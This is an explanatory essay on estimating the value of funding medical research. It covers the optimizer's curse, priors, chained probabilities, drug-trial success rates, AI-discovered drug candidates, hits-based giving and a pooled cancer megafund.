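The assumption of equal spread matters a lot for research. If speculative programmes varied four times as much in value, they would get the same weight as well-studied ones. Someone who thinks research includes a few enormous successes can therefore accept the mathematics and still make a smaller cut.

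A reader of Gelman's post pointed out that the curse is common in early medical research, where teams use small studies to decide which candidates to pursue. M72's 50% protection against tuberculosis may be an example. To the extent that funders chose it over other vaccines because of that figure, they should expect a somewhat lower one from the larger trial. Coverage Critic (2019) points out that comparing options informally doesn't avoid the curse, because it still means picking the best-looking of several uncertain options.

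### Choosing the comparison

The formula needs a prior, and the usual way to find one is reference-class forecasting. The forecaster picks a group of similar past cases, looks up how they turned out and starts from that record before considering how the new case differs.

The choice of group on which to centre the prior can matter more than the estimate itself. Constantin's estimate for ageing research is $42 per DALY, about a sixth of the $246 that her figures imply for bed nets. With an error of 1.0 and a prior centred on bed nets, the median cost after the cut is about $170 per DALY, so ageing research still looks slightly better than nets. But bed nets are an unusually good programme, and medical research seems a more natural comparison. Cotton-Barratt's estimate for medicine as a whole was $8,500 per QALY. If the prior is centred there, with the same estimate, error and spread, and a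 QALY counts the same as a DALY, the median cost is about $2,900 per DALY.

How much charities vary in cost-effectiveness also matters. David Barry, commenting on Karnofsky's essay, started with a published estimate that treating the parasitic disease schistosomiasis could save a life for $100. He assumed that only the best 5% of charities working on the disease matched that figure. The typical charity would then spend about $4,500 per life saved if costs across the middle 95% of charities varied by a factor of 10,000, but only $260 if they varied by a factor of ten. Barry thought the size of this variation was the main disagreement between GiveWell and the more optimistic Giving What We Can.

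Karnofsky did not put a number on his prior. He thinks people draw on many reference classes at once without being able to list them, so a formal prior can be less accurate than a gut feeling. He accepts that a gut feeling can also be an excuse for believing what one wants to, and that outsiders can check a formula more easily. For his own prior he drew on GiveWell's experience that the more closely it looked into an estimate, the more unjustified optimism it found.

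### Cancer as a precedent for ageing

In an online exchange from around the end of 2020, two people disagreed about the right comparison. One had written a long post arguing that researchers would soon slow or reverse human ageing, noting that treatments had extended life in yeast, worms, flies and mice by between 30% and 1,000%.

A critic replied that the gains shrank as the animals got larger and more complex. A cancer researcher had once told the critic that scientists had effectively cured cancer in mice, yet people still die of it. The critic wasn't sure this was true, but was confident that progress had been slower than optimists expected in 1971, when the United States launched its national cancer programme. Books on longevity from the 1980s and 1990s had made much the same case for an imminent breakthrough.

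The author answered that cancer is the wrong comparison. To cure it, doctors must kill the tumour and repair the aged tissue that helped it grow, whereas a treatment for ageing would act on the damage behind many diseases at once. On this view, drugs for Alzheimer's disease and cancer often fail because they are given too late in the ageing process. The author preferred to compare ageing research with powered flight and the Apollo programme, and pointed to human trials already under way. One trial had apparently lowered people's biological age, as measured by chemical marks on their DNA, but the critic noted that it had only ten participants.

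The author's biological argument may be correct, but reference-class forecasting exists partly because advocates of failed projects also had good reasons to think theirs was different. Flight and Apollo are weak precedents because people remember them for succeeding. The author put the chance that some senolytic drug would add at least five healthy years, if people took it from a young enough age, at 90%, but the early trial evidence was mixed. Fight Aging!'s *A Look Back at 2020* reports that Unity Biotechnology's first senolytic failed a Phase II trial that year, though the trial was for arthritis of the knee and so is only weak evidence about ageing in general.

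The cancer precedent doesn't show how much to cut an estimate either. It is some evidence that results in mice often don't carry over to people and that campaigners expect success too soon, but cancer death rates did eventually fall. The critic thought there was a better than 30% chance that the FDA would approve some anti-ageing treatment by 2030, and mainly doubted that modest treatments would quickly lead to radical ones. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how large a success to expect.

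### Chains of probabilities

Another way to temper a bold claim is to list everything that has to go right and multiply the probabilities. For three steps, A, B and C, the rule is:

*chance of all three = chance of A × chance of B if A happens × chance of C if A and B happen*

The last two are conditional probabilities, which assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. Jeff Kaufman used this method in *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?* to assess the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. He multiplied his guesses for a long list of possible failures and got odds of 1 in 567 that it would work.

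In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that such chains tend to produce answers that are too low, and called Kaufman's an egregious example. His main case was a forecast by Nate Silver, who listed six things Donald Trump needed to do to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which made his overall chance about 2%. After Trump had done four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets gave 74%.

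Yudkowsky gives three reasons why people get too low a total when they multiply the probabilities of many steps. They don't raise the later probabilities enough when they imagine the earlier steps succeeding, even though early success suggests that they were too pessimistic. They also overlook other routes to the same result. And they avoid extreme probabilities, which reduces the total by a larger proportion when there are more steps. If ten steps each have an 80% chance, the chance that all of them succeed is 11%, but someone who puts each at 70% gets 3%. With three steps, the same caution lowers the total from 51% to 34%.

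In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replies that he did use conditional probabilities and knew of no other route to revival likely enough to matter. He concedes that it is hard to imagine having been surprised several times in a row. But he thinks that a forecaster who skips the steps will overlook obstacles, and he notes that businesses successfully use such chains of probabilities to predict how many visitors will become customers. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a participant in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time.

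Neither side has systematic evidence about which error is more common. Kaufman's *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012) reports that people who had worked through the possible problems arrived at odds between 1 in 4 and 1 in 435, so the method leaves much to personal judgement. In a discussion of these estimates, a reader expected that splitting a failure into smaller categories would nearly always make it seem more likely, but that doesn't establish which level of detail gives the right answer.

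The objections are weaker for drugs already in trials. The FDA's success rate for each phase is conditional on passing the phase before, since only drugs that pass Phase I go on to Phase II. There are also only three steps, and the figures come from records of real drugs. A treatment for ageing that nobody has designed has no such records, so every step is a guess and Yudkowsky's criticisms apply fully.

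Overlooking other routes is a danger in both cases. If a candidate has a 6% chance of approval, ten independent candidates have a 46% chance of producing at least one approved drug. The chance is lower if they all rely on the same mistaken biology. Even so, a research programme is usually more likely to succeed than any one of its candidates.

### Priors that allow for rare large successes

Ord's other objection to Karnofsky was that a normal or log-normal prior is sometimes the wrong shape. A log-normal distribution looks normal on a logarithmic scale, as the prior in the worked example does. Ord thought the log-normal was a useful approximation for health programmes in poor countries, but not an exact one, because some programmes do harm and others save more money than they cost.

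The shape of the prior matters most for bold claims. In the worked example, only about one programme in 32,000 is at least 100 times as good as the benchmark, so an estimate of 100 times is much more likely to be an error than to describe a programme that good. A heavy-tailed prior can have the same centre and the same standard deviation of 0.5 but make such programmes far more common. In the one used here, programmes become about 17 times rarer with each tenfold increase in value, and about one in 570 is at least 100 times as good as the benchmark.

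| Estimate of 100 times the benchmark | Median, log-normal prior | Median, heavy-tailed prior | Mean, log-normal prior | Mean, heavy-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of 0.5 | 10 times | 20 times | 14 times | 38 times |
| Error of 1.0 | 2.5 times | 2.0 times | 4.3 times | 7.7 times |

With the rougher estimate, the heavy-tailed prior gives a slightly lower median than the log-normal prior, because it also puts more programmes close to the benchmark. But it gives a higher mean in both cases, by a factor of nearly two in one and nearly three in the other. The two priors differ more for bolder claims. If a programme is estimated at 10,000 times the benchmark, with an error of 0.5, the log-normal prior cuts the median to 100 times the benchmark, while the heavy-tailed prior cuts it only to about 2,000 times.

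Karnofsky's general point still holds, since the rougher estimate still gets the larger cut. But a claim doesn't deserve an ever larger discount just for being extravagant. To know which prior is right, a funder would need good evidence about the rarest successes, and such evidence is scarce because those successes are rare. Errors can also be heavy-tailed, as titotal notes, which makes the optimizer's curse worse.

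### Counting one doubt twice

A funder who has already reduced a treatment's estimated value to allow for the chance of failure at each step may reduce it again using a prior based on past experience. Whether the second reduction is a mistake depends on its purpose.

Noah Haber, a winner of GiveWell's contest for criticism, suggested that GiveWell calculate a range for each programme's cost-effectiveness and rank programmes by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) replies that this would overcorrect, because its analysts already reduce doubtful inputs. For example, one trial found that treating children for worms raised their adult income, but GiveWell counts only 13% of the effect, because nobody has replicated it and it seems implausibly large. GiveWell prefers to adjust inputs rather than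 final results because it finds the plausibility of an effect on income easier to judge than that of a cost-effectiveness figure.

titotal agrees that a full correction for the optimizer's curse on top of the 13% would count some of the same doubt twice. But he suspects that GiveWell still favours uncertain programmes, because it seems to judge each one separately and make no allowance for having picked the winners. GiveWell admits that it can't tell whether its adjustments bring it closer to the truth, since it hardly ever observes the true values.

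Suppose a research programme has a 10% chance of success and would be 100 times as good as the benchmark if it succeeded. Its expected value is 10 times the benchmark. The funder may still be wrong about the size of the benefit, the cost or the 10% itself, and can legitimately cut the estimate again for those errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the earlier log-normal prior reduces the median to 3.2 times the benchmark. If the funder raises the standard deviation to 1.0 because the treatment might fail, the median falls to 1.6 times, but this counts the risk of failure twice, since the 10% already includes it.

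Doing the steps in the wrong order can cause the same mistake. A prior based on what past programmes achieved, including those that achieved nothing, already reflects the usual rate of failure. The funder should therefore compare it with the programme's expected value, which is 10 times the benchmark. If the funder first shrinks the 100 towards that prior, giving 10, and then multiplies by the 10% chance of success, the result is 1, and the programme looks no better than the benchmark.

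## The view that the chance should be worked out stage by stage

A funder can estimate the chance of success for a treatment already in human trials from the record of thousands of earlier candidates that went through the same kinds of trial. Drug developers use that record to estimate how likely a new candidate is to pass each stage. They combine these chances with the cost and timing of the stages to calculate the candidate's risk-adjusted net present value (rNPV), which helps them decide whether to keep developing a drug and what to pay for one.

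### Multiplying through the stages

The rNPV is what the developer expects to gain minus what it expects to spend:

*rNPV = P × V ÷ (1 + r)^T − the sum, over all stages, of q × c ÷ (1 + r)^t*

P is the chance of approval, V is what the drug would be worth on the day of approval, and T is the number of years until then. For each stage, q is the chance that the candidate reaches it, c is its cost, and t is the number of years until it begins. The annual interest rate, r, reduces the present value of later sums, because money in hand today could earn interest.

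The costs in this example are invented, but the success rates come from BIO's *New Clinical Development Success Rates 2011-2020 Report*. BIO is the main trade association for biotechnology companies, and it expects investors to use the rates in this kind of valuation.

| Stage | Cost | Chance of getting this far | Expected cost | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | $10 million | 100% | $10.0 million | 52.0% |
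| Phase II | $40 million | 52.0% | $20.8 million | 28.9% |
| Phase III | $150 million | 15.0% | $22.5 million | 57.8% |
| Regulator's review | $5 million | 8.7% | $0.4 million | 90.6% |
| Approval | $205 million in all | 7.9% | $53.8 million in all | |

A developer can expect to spend about $54 million on each candidate that enters Phase I. It needs about 13 such candidates for each approval, so an approval costs about $680 million.

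Accounting for time raises the drug's break-even value further. Suppose the four stages take one, two, three and one years, the interest rate is 10%, and the drug would be worth $2 billion on approval. The present value of the expected gain is then $81 million and that of the expected cost is $46 million, so the rNPV is $35 million. The drug would have to be worth about $1.1 billion on approval to break even.

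Some investors allow for failure by raising the interest rate. If they also multiply by the success rates, they count the risk of failure twice. At an interest rate of 25%, the same candidate's rNPV falls to about −$5 million, so the investor would turn down a good project.

A charity can use health in place of V. In the earlier invented example, a $10 million project that might avert 50,000 deaths cost $2,000 per expected death averted. At $680 million per approval, the same treatment costs about $13,700 per death averted, not counting delivery. The main difference is that $10 million now pays only for Phase I. A charity could stop after Phase I and hope a company would fund the later trials, but it couldn't claim the whole benefit, because the company could have spent its money on something else.

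### The option to stop

If the developer had to commit to every stage at the start, each candidate would cost the full $205 million and each approval would cost $2.6 billion. Being able to stop after a bad result cuts the cost per approval by almost three-quarters. The saving is this large because most failures happen in the early trials, which cost less.

The developer repeats the calculation before each stage and ignores what it has already spent. In the example, the candidate's value rises from $35 million before Phase I to $95 million before Phase II and $563 million before Phase III. Before Phase III, continuing is worthwhile as long as the chance of approval is above about 11%, so a company can be right to run a large trial that it expects to fail.

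Stopping failures earlier also saves money. Suppose a stricter Phase I lets only 40% of candidates through, but all the extra candidates it stops would have failed in Phase II. The chance of approval is still 7.9%, but the cost per approval falls from about $680 million to $620 million.

Little of this option remains for M72, the tuberculosis vaccine, because nearly all the remaining cost is its $550 million Phase III trial. At BIO's rates, a vaccine at this stage has a 52% chance of approval, so the cost is about $1.05 billion per approval. Using the FDA's figure of 25–30% for passing Phase III instead, with BIO's rate for the regulator's review, roughly doubles the cost per approval, to between $2.0 billion and $2.4 billion.

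### Why published rates differ

The rates most people quote come from Biomedtracker, a commercial database that now belongs to the data company Citeline. The first analysis, in 2014, gave the familiar overall success rate of about 10%. BIO's *Clinical Development Success Rates 2006-2015* (2016) and its later report used the same database. The newest analysis in the series is Chancellor's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024), a Citeline white paper. Two academic teams used different methods and got higher overall rates.

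| Analysis | Years covered | Unit of counting | Chance of approval from Phase I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedtracker's first analysis | 2003–2011 | One drug for one disease | 10.4% |
| BIO, first report | 2006–2015 | One drug for one disease | 9.6% |
| BIO, second report | 2011–2020 | One drug for one disease | 7.9% |
| Chancellor | 2014–2023 | One drug for one disease | 6.7% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2000–2015 | One drug for one disease | 13.8% |
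| Schuhmacher and colleagues | 2006–2022 | One drug, first approval only | 14.3% |

The estimates differ partly because some count drugs and others count programmes, each of which tests one drug for one disease. Alemtuzumab was approved for a type of leukaemia in 2001 and for multiple sclerosis in 2014, so it is one drug but two programmes. If a company tests a drug in five diseases and gets it approved for one, the success rate is 20% by programme and 100% by drug. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) counted by drug and covered only large companies, whose individual rates ranged from 8% to 23%. A funder who wants a tuberculosis vaccine needs the rate by programme, because it would gain little from a product that worked only for another disease.

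Unfinished programmes cause another difference. Suppose 100 candidates enter Phase II, and by the end of the study period 20 have moved on, 40 have stopped and 40 are still in trials. Biomedtracker's method leaves out the unfinished 40 and gives a success rate of 33%. Counting them as failures gives 20%. The rate once those trials end could be from 20% to 60%, and 33% will be too high if companies are slower to give up on failures than to promote successes.

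Schuhmacher and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the number of approvals by the number of drugs that entered Phase I. But some of those approvals belong to drugs that entered trials before 2006, and some recent entrants haven't had time to finish. These errors roughly cancel out only if the number of new candidates stays fairly steady.

The records also have gaps. In *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) assumed that a drug with Phase I and Phase III records but no Phase II record had passed Phase II. A method based only on observed steps would miss that success. They used 406,038 trial records covering more than 21,000 compounds, and argued that earlier estimates relied on fairly small samples from industry-curated databases.

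Their overall rate is about twice Chancellor's, but their rate for cancer drugs is lower, at 3.4% against 4.7%. A funder who takes the cancer rate from one source and the overall rate from the other will misjudge how much less likely cancer drugs are to succeed than drugs in general.

### Why the rates have fallen

The Biomedtracker series uses much the same method each time, so the fall from 10.4% to 6.7% needs another explanation. The largest change is in Phase I, where the pass rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23. Phase I used to be mainly a safety test in healthy volunteers. Chancellor says companies now often enrol patients and look for early signs of an effect, so they can drop weak candidates before the expensive trials.

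That kind of fall can be partly an illusion. The overall rate multiplies the pass rates for each phase over the same ten years, but most of the drugs in Phase III during those years had left Phase I some time before. When companies tighten Phase I, its pass rate drops at once, but the later rates take years to rise because the better candidates must first reach those phases. If the Phase I rate fell from 52% to 40% and the later rates had not yet changed, the published chance of approval would fall from 7.9% to 6.1%, even if the stricter test had stopped only drugs that were going to fail.

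This can't be the full explanation, because success rates in Phase II and Phase III have fallen too. Chancellor finds the Phase III dip worrying because failures there cost the most. One reason for that dip is that companies and universities rushed many COVID-19 treatments into large trials, and most of them failed.

Crowding is another explanation for the fall. Cancer makes up a growing share of drug development, and many companies pursue close copies of the same idea. Only the most distinctive of these drugs have good commercial prospects, so companies abandon the others. But the growth of cancer research can't account for much of the fall. If cancer drugs have a 4.7% chance of success and all other drugs have 8%, raising cancer's share of candidates from 30% to 40% lowers the average only from 7.0% to 6.7%. Most of the decline must have happened within disease areas.

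It is even somewhat unclear whether success rates have recently risen or fallen. IQVIA Institute's *Global Trends in R&D 2024* (2024) found that they had risen from historic lows to their highest level since 2018. One good year is consistent with a falling ten-year average, but less so with Citeline's low rates for 2021–23. Failure has long been the normal result. *Need for NAMs*, a 2026 review that argues for alternatives to animal testing, gathered failure rates from 25 publications covering trials since 1963. Its follow-up, *Six decades of evidence*, put the range at roughly 80% to 91%, with the peak in the 2000s and 2010s.

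A lower success rate isn't necessarily bad, since companies could raise it by developing only slight variations on existing drugs. Chancellor suggests that part of the decline may come from companies taking on harder diseases, such as Alzheimer's, where a success would be worth more. With Citeline's newest pass rates and the same invented costs, the cost per approval is about $735 million. That is only 8% more than with BIO's rates, although the chance of approval is 15% lower, because more candidates now fail before they reach the expensive stages.

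### Failures that are not about the drug

An approval rate reflects both whether treatments work and whether their owners want to keep funding them. Epistemic AI (2026), a company that sells software for analysing research, reports that business decisions are the leading reason for terminating Phase II and III trials. *Six decades of evidence*, by contrast, attributes about 77% of reported clinical failures to biological factors.

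These findings don't necessarily conflict. Many drugs fail in trials that run to completion, so these failures don't appear in a list of terminated trials. A company may also drop a drug with mediocre early results and call it a business decision.

The distinction matters to charities because they don't need a product to be profitable. Suppose that 77% of Phase II failures are biological and that companies stopped the other 23% for reasons that wouldn't apply to a charity. If the stopped drugs would otherwise have passed at the same rate as the rest, the Phase II pass rate without commercial stops would be about 35% instead of 29%. A non-profit developer such as Gates MRI might reasonably start from the higher figure. But the adjustment is modest, and a charity that kept every unprofitable candidate going would also have to pay for the ones that failed.

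### Genetic evidence

Human genetics is one of the few well-tested ways to improve on the average. Most drugs act on a protein, and a gene carries the instructions for making that protein. If people who inherit a particular version of the gene are more likely to get a disease, the protein probably helps cause the disease, so a drug that acts on it has a better chance of working.

Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, tested this with 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease. In 2,166 of these pairs, other research had linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar one. Those pairs were 2.6 times as likely as the rest to get from Phase I to the market.

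The advantage was larger, at 3.7 times, when the evidence came from conditions that a fault in a single gene can cause. In those cases researchers can be more confident that they have the right gene. The advantage also varied between disease areas and was generally largest in Phases II and III, which test whether a drug works. The strength of the genetic effect made no clear difference. Researchers can still identify a good target from a gene version that barely changes someone's risk, because a drug may alter the protein much more than the gene version does.

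If 5% of candidates have genetic support and the average chance of approval is 7.9%, a ratio of 2.6 implies a chance of about 19% for candidates with support and 7.3% for the rest. The cost per approval falls by a smaller factor than the chance rises, because more candidates go on to the $150 million Phase III trial. If the higher chance comes from pass rates of 50% in Phase II and 80% in Phase III, the expected cost per candidate rises from $54 million to $71 million, and the cost per approval falls from $680 million to about $380 million.

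The main weakness in the evidence is that researchers found most of the genetic links after the drug programmes had begun, whereas a funder needs to know whether a link that is already known predicts later success. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that it did for single-gene conditions. They also found that genetic evidence more than doubled the chance of approval when the responsible gene was clear. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* found that trials that ended early had 27% lower odds of having genetic support.

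Genetic support is much better at ranking candidates than at finding them. Before 2020, large genetic surveys had linked 217 genes to type 2 diabetes. Excluding those that also had single-gene evidence, only one was the target of a marketed diabetes drug. Of 19 genes with single-gene evidence, four were targets of marketed drugs. Genetic discoveries also take a long time to lead to drugs. In the drug programmes they inspired, the first trial came on average 13 years after the discovery, and approval came 21 years after it.

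Few developers have used this information. Minikel and colleagues found genetic support for only 4.8% of the pairs in active trials, about the same as for abandoned pairs. Their method applies only to drugs with a human target, so it can't be used for a vaccine like M72, which trains the immune system to recognise a bacterium.

### Choosing patients and measuring effects early

Biomarkers are measurable signs of what is happening in the body, such as a mutation in a tumour or the level of a protein in the blood. Developers use them to pick patients who are likely to respond, and to check in a small trial whether a drug acts on its target. Wong and colleagues found higher success rates in trials that used biomarkers to select patients.

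*Challenges and potential of using digital biomarkers in healthcare and clinical trials* reports that assessments based on biomarkers raised Pfizer's Phase II pass rate from 19% to 53%. If the other pass rates stayed the same, that would nearly triple the chance of approval. But this is a before-and-after comparison at a single company, and a company that becomes stricter about biomarkers probably becomes stricter about other things too.

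Biomarkers can also change what counts as success. A drug that works only in patients with a rare mutation is more likely to pass its trials if the developer enrols only those patients, but it will then help fewer people. A funder who raises P for this reason should usually reduce V.

### Candidates discovered with AI

Developers use AI to choose drug targets and design molecules. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) examined candidates from companies built around AI and found that 80–90% had passed Phase I, far more than usual. In Phase II the pass rate was about 40%, which the paper described as similar to the historical average. The sample was small. If there were ten candidates, for example, a 40% pass rate would be compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 69%.

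The value of the Phase I results depends on what happens afterwards. The table uses a Phase I pass rate of 85%, the invented costs from earlier, and BIO's rates for Phase III and the regulator's review.

| Assumption about AI candidates | Phase II pass rate | Chance of approval | Cost per approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both early results hold up | 40% | 18% | $540 million |
| Phase II is no better than average | 28.9% | 13% | $630 million |
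| The extra Phase I successes all fail in Phase II | 17.7% | 7.9% | $850 million |
| For comparison: BIO's average for all candidates | 28.9% | 7.9% | $680 million |

Even in the best case, the chance of approval more than doubles but the cost per approval falls by only about a fifth, because many more candidates go on to the expensive trials. In the worst case, AI makes each approval more expensive. A molecule can pass Phase I because it is safe and well absorbed, yet act on a protein that has little to do with the disease.

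By late 2026 there was still little evidence. IntuitionLabs (2026), a consultancy, reported in October that the FDA had not yet fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed. It also cites an analysis in which only eight AI candidates, 6.8% of those covered, had completed Phase II. The most advanced is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a small Phase II trial, the amount of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres among those taking the drug and fell by 20 millilitres among those on a placebo. The first patient in its Phase III trial received a dose in September 2026.

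Others have done less well. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that Verge Genomics used AI to identify a candidate for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug got no further than an early trial. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) describes a drug from Recursion, another AI company, that proved safe in a mid-stage trial but showed little evidence of working.

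*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, calls the clinical impact of AI "disappointingly limited". *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) summarises the review's argument that AI has become good at identifying drug candidates, but that these run into the same difficulty in Phase II trials as other drugs. An essay in the Timmerman Report, a biotechnology newsletter, explains the review's reasoning. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, had unusually suitable data to learn from, but the data are much poorer for most of the questions that decide whether a drug will help a patient.

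This is a fair account of the results so far, but they come from older technology. A drug with Phase II results in 2026 was usually designed several years earlier, and AI has improved greatly since then. The record of AI candidates is therefore a weak guide to the ones developers are designing now.

A stronger reason for caution is that Phases II and III account for about 80% of the expected cost in the worked example, so designing molecules faster would save little unless the molecules also did better in those trials. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor whom Primack and Rychlewski quote, fears that AI will help with statistics and paperwork but not with the slow work of setting up trials at hundreds of sites and enrolling patients. AI can also help tailor treatments rather than discover them. Merck and Moderna use it to choose the tumour targets for each patient in a cancer treatment that recently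 succeeded in Phase III.

### Approval is not the same as benefit

A developer can count approval as success, because approval lets it sell the drug. A health funder wants longer or better lives, and regulators approve many drugs that add little of either. The gap between approval and benefit is clear in cancer treatment. Over the past two decades, most FDA approvals of drugs for adult cancers were for new uses of existing drugs and rested on surrogate endpoints, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*. A surrogate endpoint stands in for the result that patients care about. For example, a trial might measure the time before a tumour grows instead of how long the patient lives.

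If one approved drug in five brought a large benefit, a candidate entering Phase I would have a 1.6% chance of becoming such a drug, and each such drug would cost about $3.4 billion. The one-in-five share is invented, but the method has no standard figure to replace it. Approval rates are precise partly because approvals are easy to count.

Data are also scarce on what happens before Phase I. Knowledge Portal, a research synthesis on drug development, found plenty of public data on the length of trials and regulatory reviews but very little on how long products spend in preclinical work. *Challenges and potential of using digital biomarkers* puts the share of early-stage candidates that reach the market at below 1%, but that share depends heavily on when an idea starts to count as a candidate.

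For research on ageing, these gaps often account for most of the difficulty in estimating the chance of success. An estimate for a senolytic drug already in trials can use the rate for similar drugs, but choosing those drugs takes judgement, because a treatment for ageing doesn't belong to any one disease area. Citeline puts the chance of approval at 14.8% for candidates for metabolic diseases, 6.0% for cardiovascular diseases and 5.3% for neurological diseases. A treatment that nobody has designed has to become a candidate before any of these rates apply. If candidates have a 7.9% chance of approval, the treatment's overall chance is 0.8% if it has a 10% chance of becoming a candidate and 0.08% if it has a 1% chance, and the stage rates can't show which is closer.

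## The view that rare large successes pay for many failures

Past trials can't show how likely a treatment is to succeed if nobody has designed it yet. In *Hits-based giving*, an essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) offers a way to fund such work without a good estimate for each project. He suggests that a few enormous successes may account for most of the good that philanthropy does. If so, a funder should judge its portfolio by the total and expect most of the projects to fail. In a talk that Open Philanthropy (2017) transcribed, he imagined ten big bets, of which nine fail "miserably and even comically" and the tenth makes the whole set worthwhile.

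The hypothetical research project described earlier, which has a 10% chance of preventing 50,000 deaths, is a bet of this kind. A funder who required at least a 50% chance of success would reject it, even though its expected benefit per dollar is higher than the proven treatment's.

### The historical case

Karnofsky's main evidence is a handful of famous gifts. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crop yields in poor countries, which many people believe set off the Green Revolution and saved over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick alone funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors in the United States paid for long-term legal projects whose success nobody could predict, and these projects changed how the legal profession works. Karnofsky chose these cases for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good.

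Successes this large could pay for many failures. Suppose the Rockefeller Foundation deserves credit for only 1% of a billion lives saved, or 10 million. Averting that many deaths with the proven treatment, at $5,000 each, would cost $50 billion, enough to fund 5,000 failed projects at $10 million each.

These examples may reflect survivorship bias, since people remember the gifts that worked. Karnofsky replies in Open Philanthropy's essay that the donors would have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists even before they made the gifts, so he didn't have to search thousands of names to find them. That is a reasonable defence of the claim that big successes happen, but it doesn't give a success rate, because he didn't count the projects that failed and only one of his three examples is a medical product.

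He also argues that foundations are well suited to funding long shots. They don't need to make a profit, they can wait decades for a result, and they don't have to persuade a wide audience. Venture capitalists already depend on a few big successes for their profits, and he thinks philanthropists have even more reason to work this way. But an investor eventually sees the profit, whereas a foundation may never learn how much its research improved health.

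### How unequal the returns on medical research are

The evidence that medical research has heavy-tailed returns is too weak to support the argument. Dizikes (2012), in *How better financing could help create new cancer drugs*, says that a small number of drug investments earn large profits and many others return nothing. This claim is about profit and would be true even if every successful drug earned the same amount. Dalton's estimates for diseases of poor countries differed by a factor of about 2,000, but mostly because some of those diseases are far more common than others.

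Funders who expect a few large successes to make up for many failures are assuming that health gains are spread very unequally across research projects. Nobody seems to have measured this spread for a large set of projects, including the failures. The assumption is plausible, since one vaccine can protect most of the world's children while another approved drug adds a few weeks of life for patients with a rare cancer.

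### Why a bad result costs only the research

Another argument for risky research, which doesn't depend on enormous successes, is that nobody has to use a new treatment. A sensible funder adopts one only if it beats the best existing treatment, so the funder loses only what it spent on the research if the result is disappointing, while a good result improves everything it buys afterwards.

Suppose a funder has m dollars in total and spends c of them on research. The research has a chance, p, of producing a treatment n times as cost-effective as the best existing one. If it works, the funder spends the remaining money on the new treatment, and if it fails, on the old one. The research is worth funding if:

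*p × (n − 1) > c ÷ (m − c)*

The left side is the expected improvement in what each remaining dollar buys, and the right side is the cost of the research as a share of those remaining dollars. If the funder has $101 million and the research costs $1 million, the right side is 1%. Research on a treatment that would be 25% better is then justified if its chance of success is above 4%. If the treatment would be twice as good, the chance only has to be above 1%. For a funder with $11 million, these chances would have to be ten times as high.

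New treatments can be better or worse by any amount, and the more their quality varies, the more the research is worth. In the next example, the research again costs $1 million, and the funder has $200 million left to spend afterwards. The funder expects the new treatment to be 25% *less* cost-effective than the existing one, which is already the best of many. The last two columns compare the value of a dollar of research with that of a dollar spent on the existing treatment, first assuming a bell curve, then a log-normal distribution with the same mean and spread but a longer upper tail.

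| Standard deviation, as a share of the existing treatment's cost-effectiveness | Chance that the new treatment is better (bell curve) | Value of research (bell curve) | Value of research (log-normal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 0.04 times | 0.1 times |
| 15% | 5% | 0.6 times | 1.1 times |
| 20% | 11% | 2.0 times | 3.1 times |
| 25% | 16% | 4.2 times | 5.7 times |
| 30% | 20% | 6.8 times | 8.7 times |

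With a standard deviation of 20% to 25%, research does roughly two to six times as much good per dollar as the existing treatment, even though the new treatment will probably be worse. At 25%, the log-normal version is worth more because its successes are larger, although its chance of producing a better treatment is slightly lower, at 15%.

These figures depend heavily on the $200 million. If the funder could usefully spend only $20 million on the new treatment, every figure would fall by a factor of ten, and research would be the worse option in every row. The example also assumes that $1 million is enough to develop a treatment and find out whether it is better. That may be realistic for a new way of delivering bed nets, but M72's Phase III trial alone costs $550 million. However, health services and other charities may also adopt a good treatment, so the relevant budget can be much larger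 than the funder's own.

### Pooling 150 cancer projects

In 2012 the economist Andrew Lo and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed financing cancer research through a "megafund", a single fund that would own many drug projects. In *Can Financial Engineering Cure Cancer?*, Fagnan, Fernandez and colleagues (2013) use a simplified example in which each project costs $200 million, takes ten years and has a 5% chance of success. A successful drug earns $2 billion a year for the next ten years, which is worth $12.3 billion at approval.

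Someone who invests in one project has a 95% chance of losing everything. A fund with 150 projects costs $30 billion and can expect 7.5 successes. If the projects are independent, the chance of at least three successes follows from the chances of getting fewer:

1. The chance that all 150 fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself 150 times, or about 0.05%.
2. The chance of exactly one success is 150 × 0.05 × 0.95 to the power 149, or 0.36%.
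3. There are 11,175 possible pairs of projects, so the chance of exactly two successes is 11,175 × 0.05² × 0.95 to the power 148, or 1.4%.
4. These add up to 1.8%, which leaves a 98.2% chance of three or more.

Even five or more successes have a probability of 87.44%, according to slides by Lo (2021).

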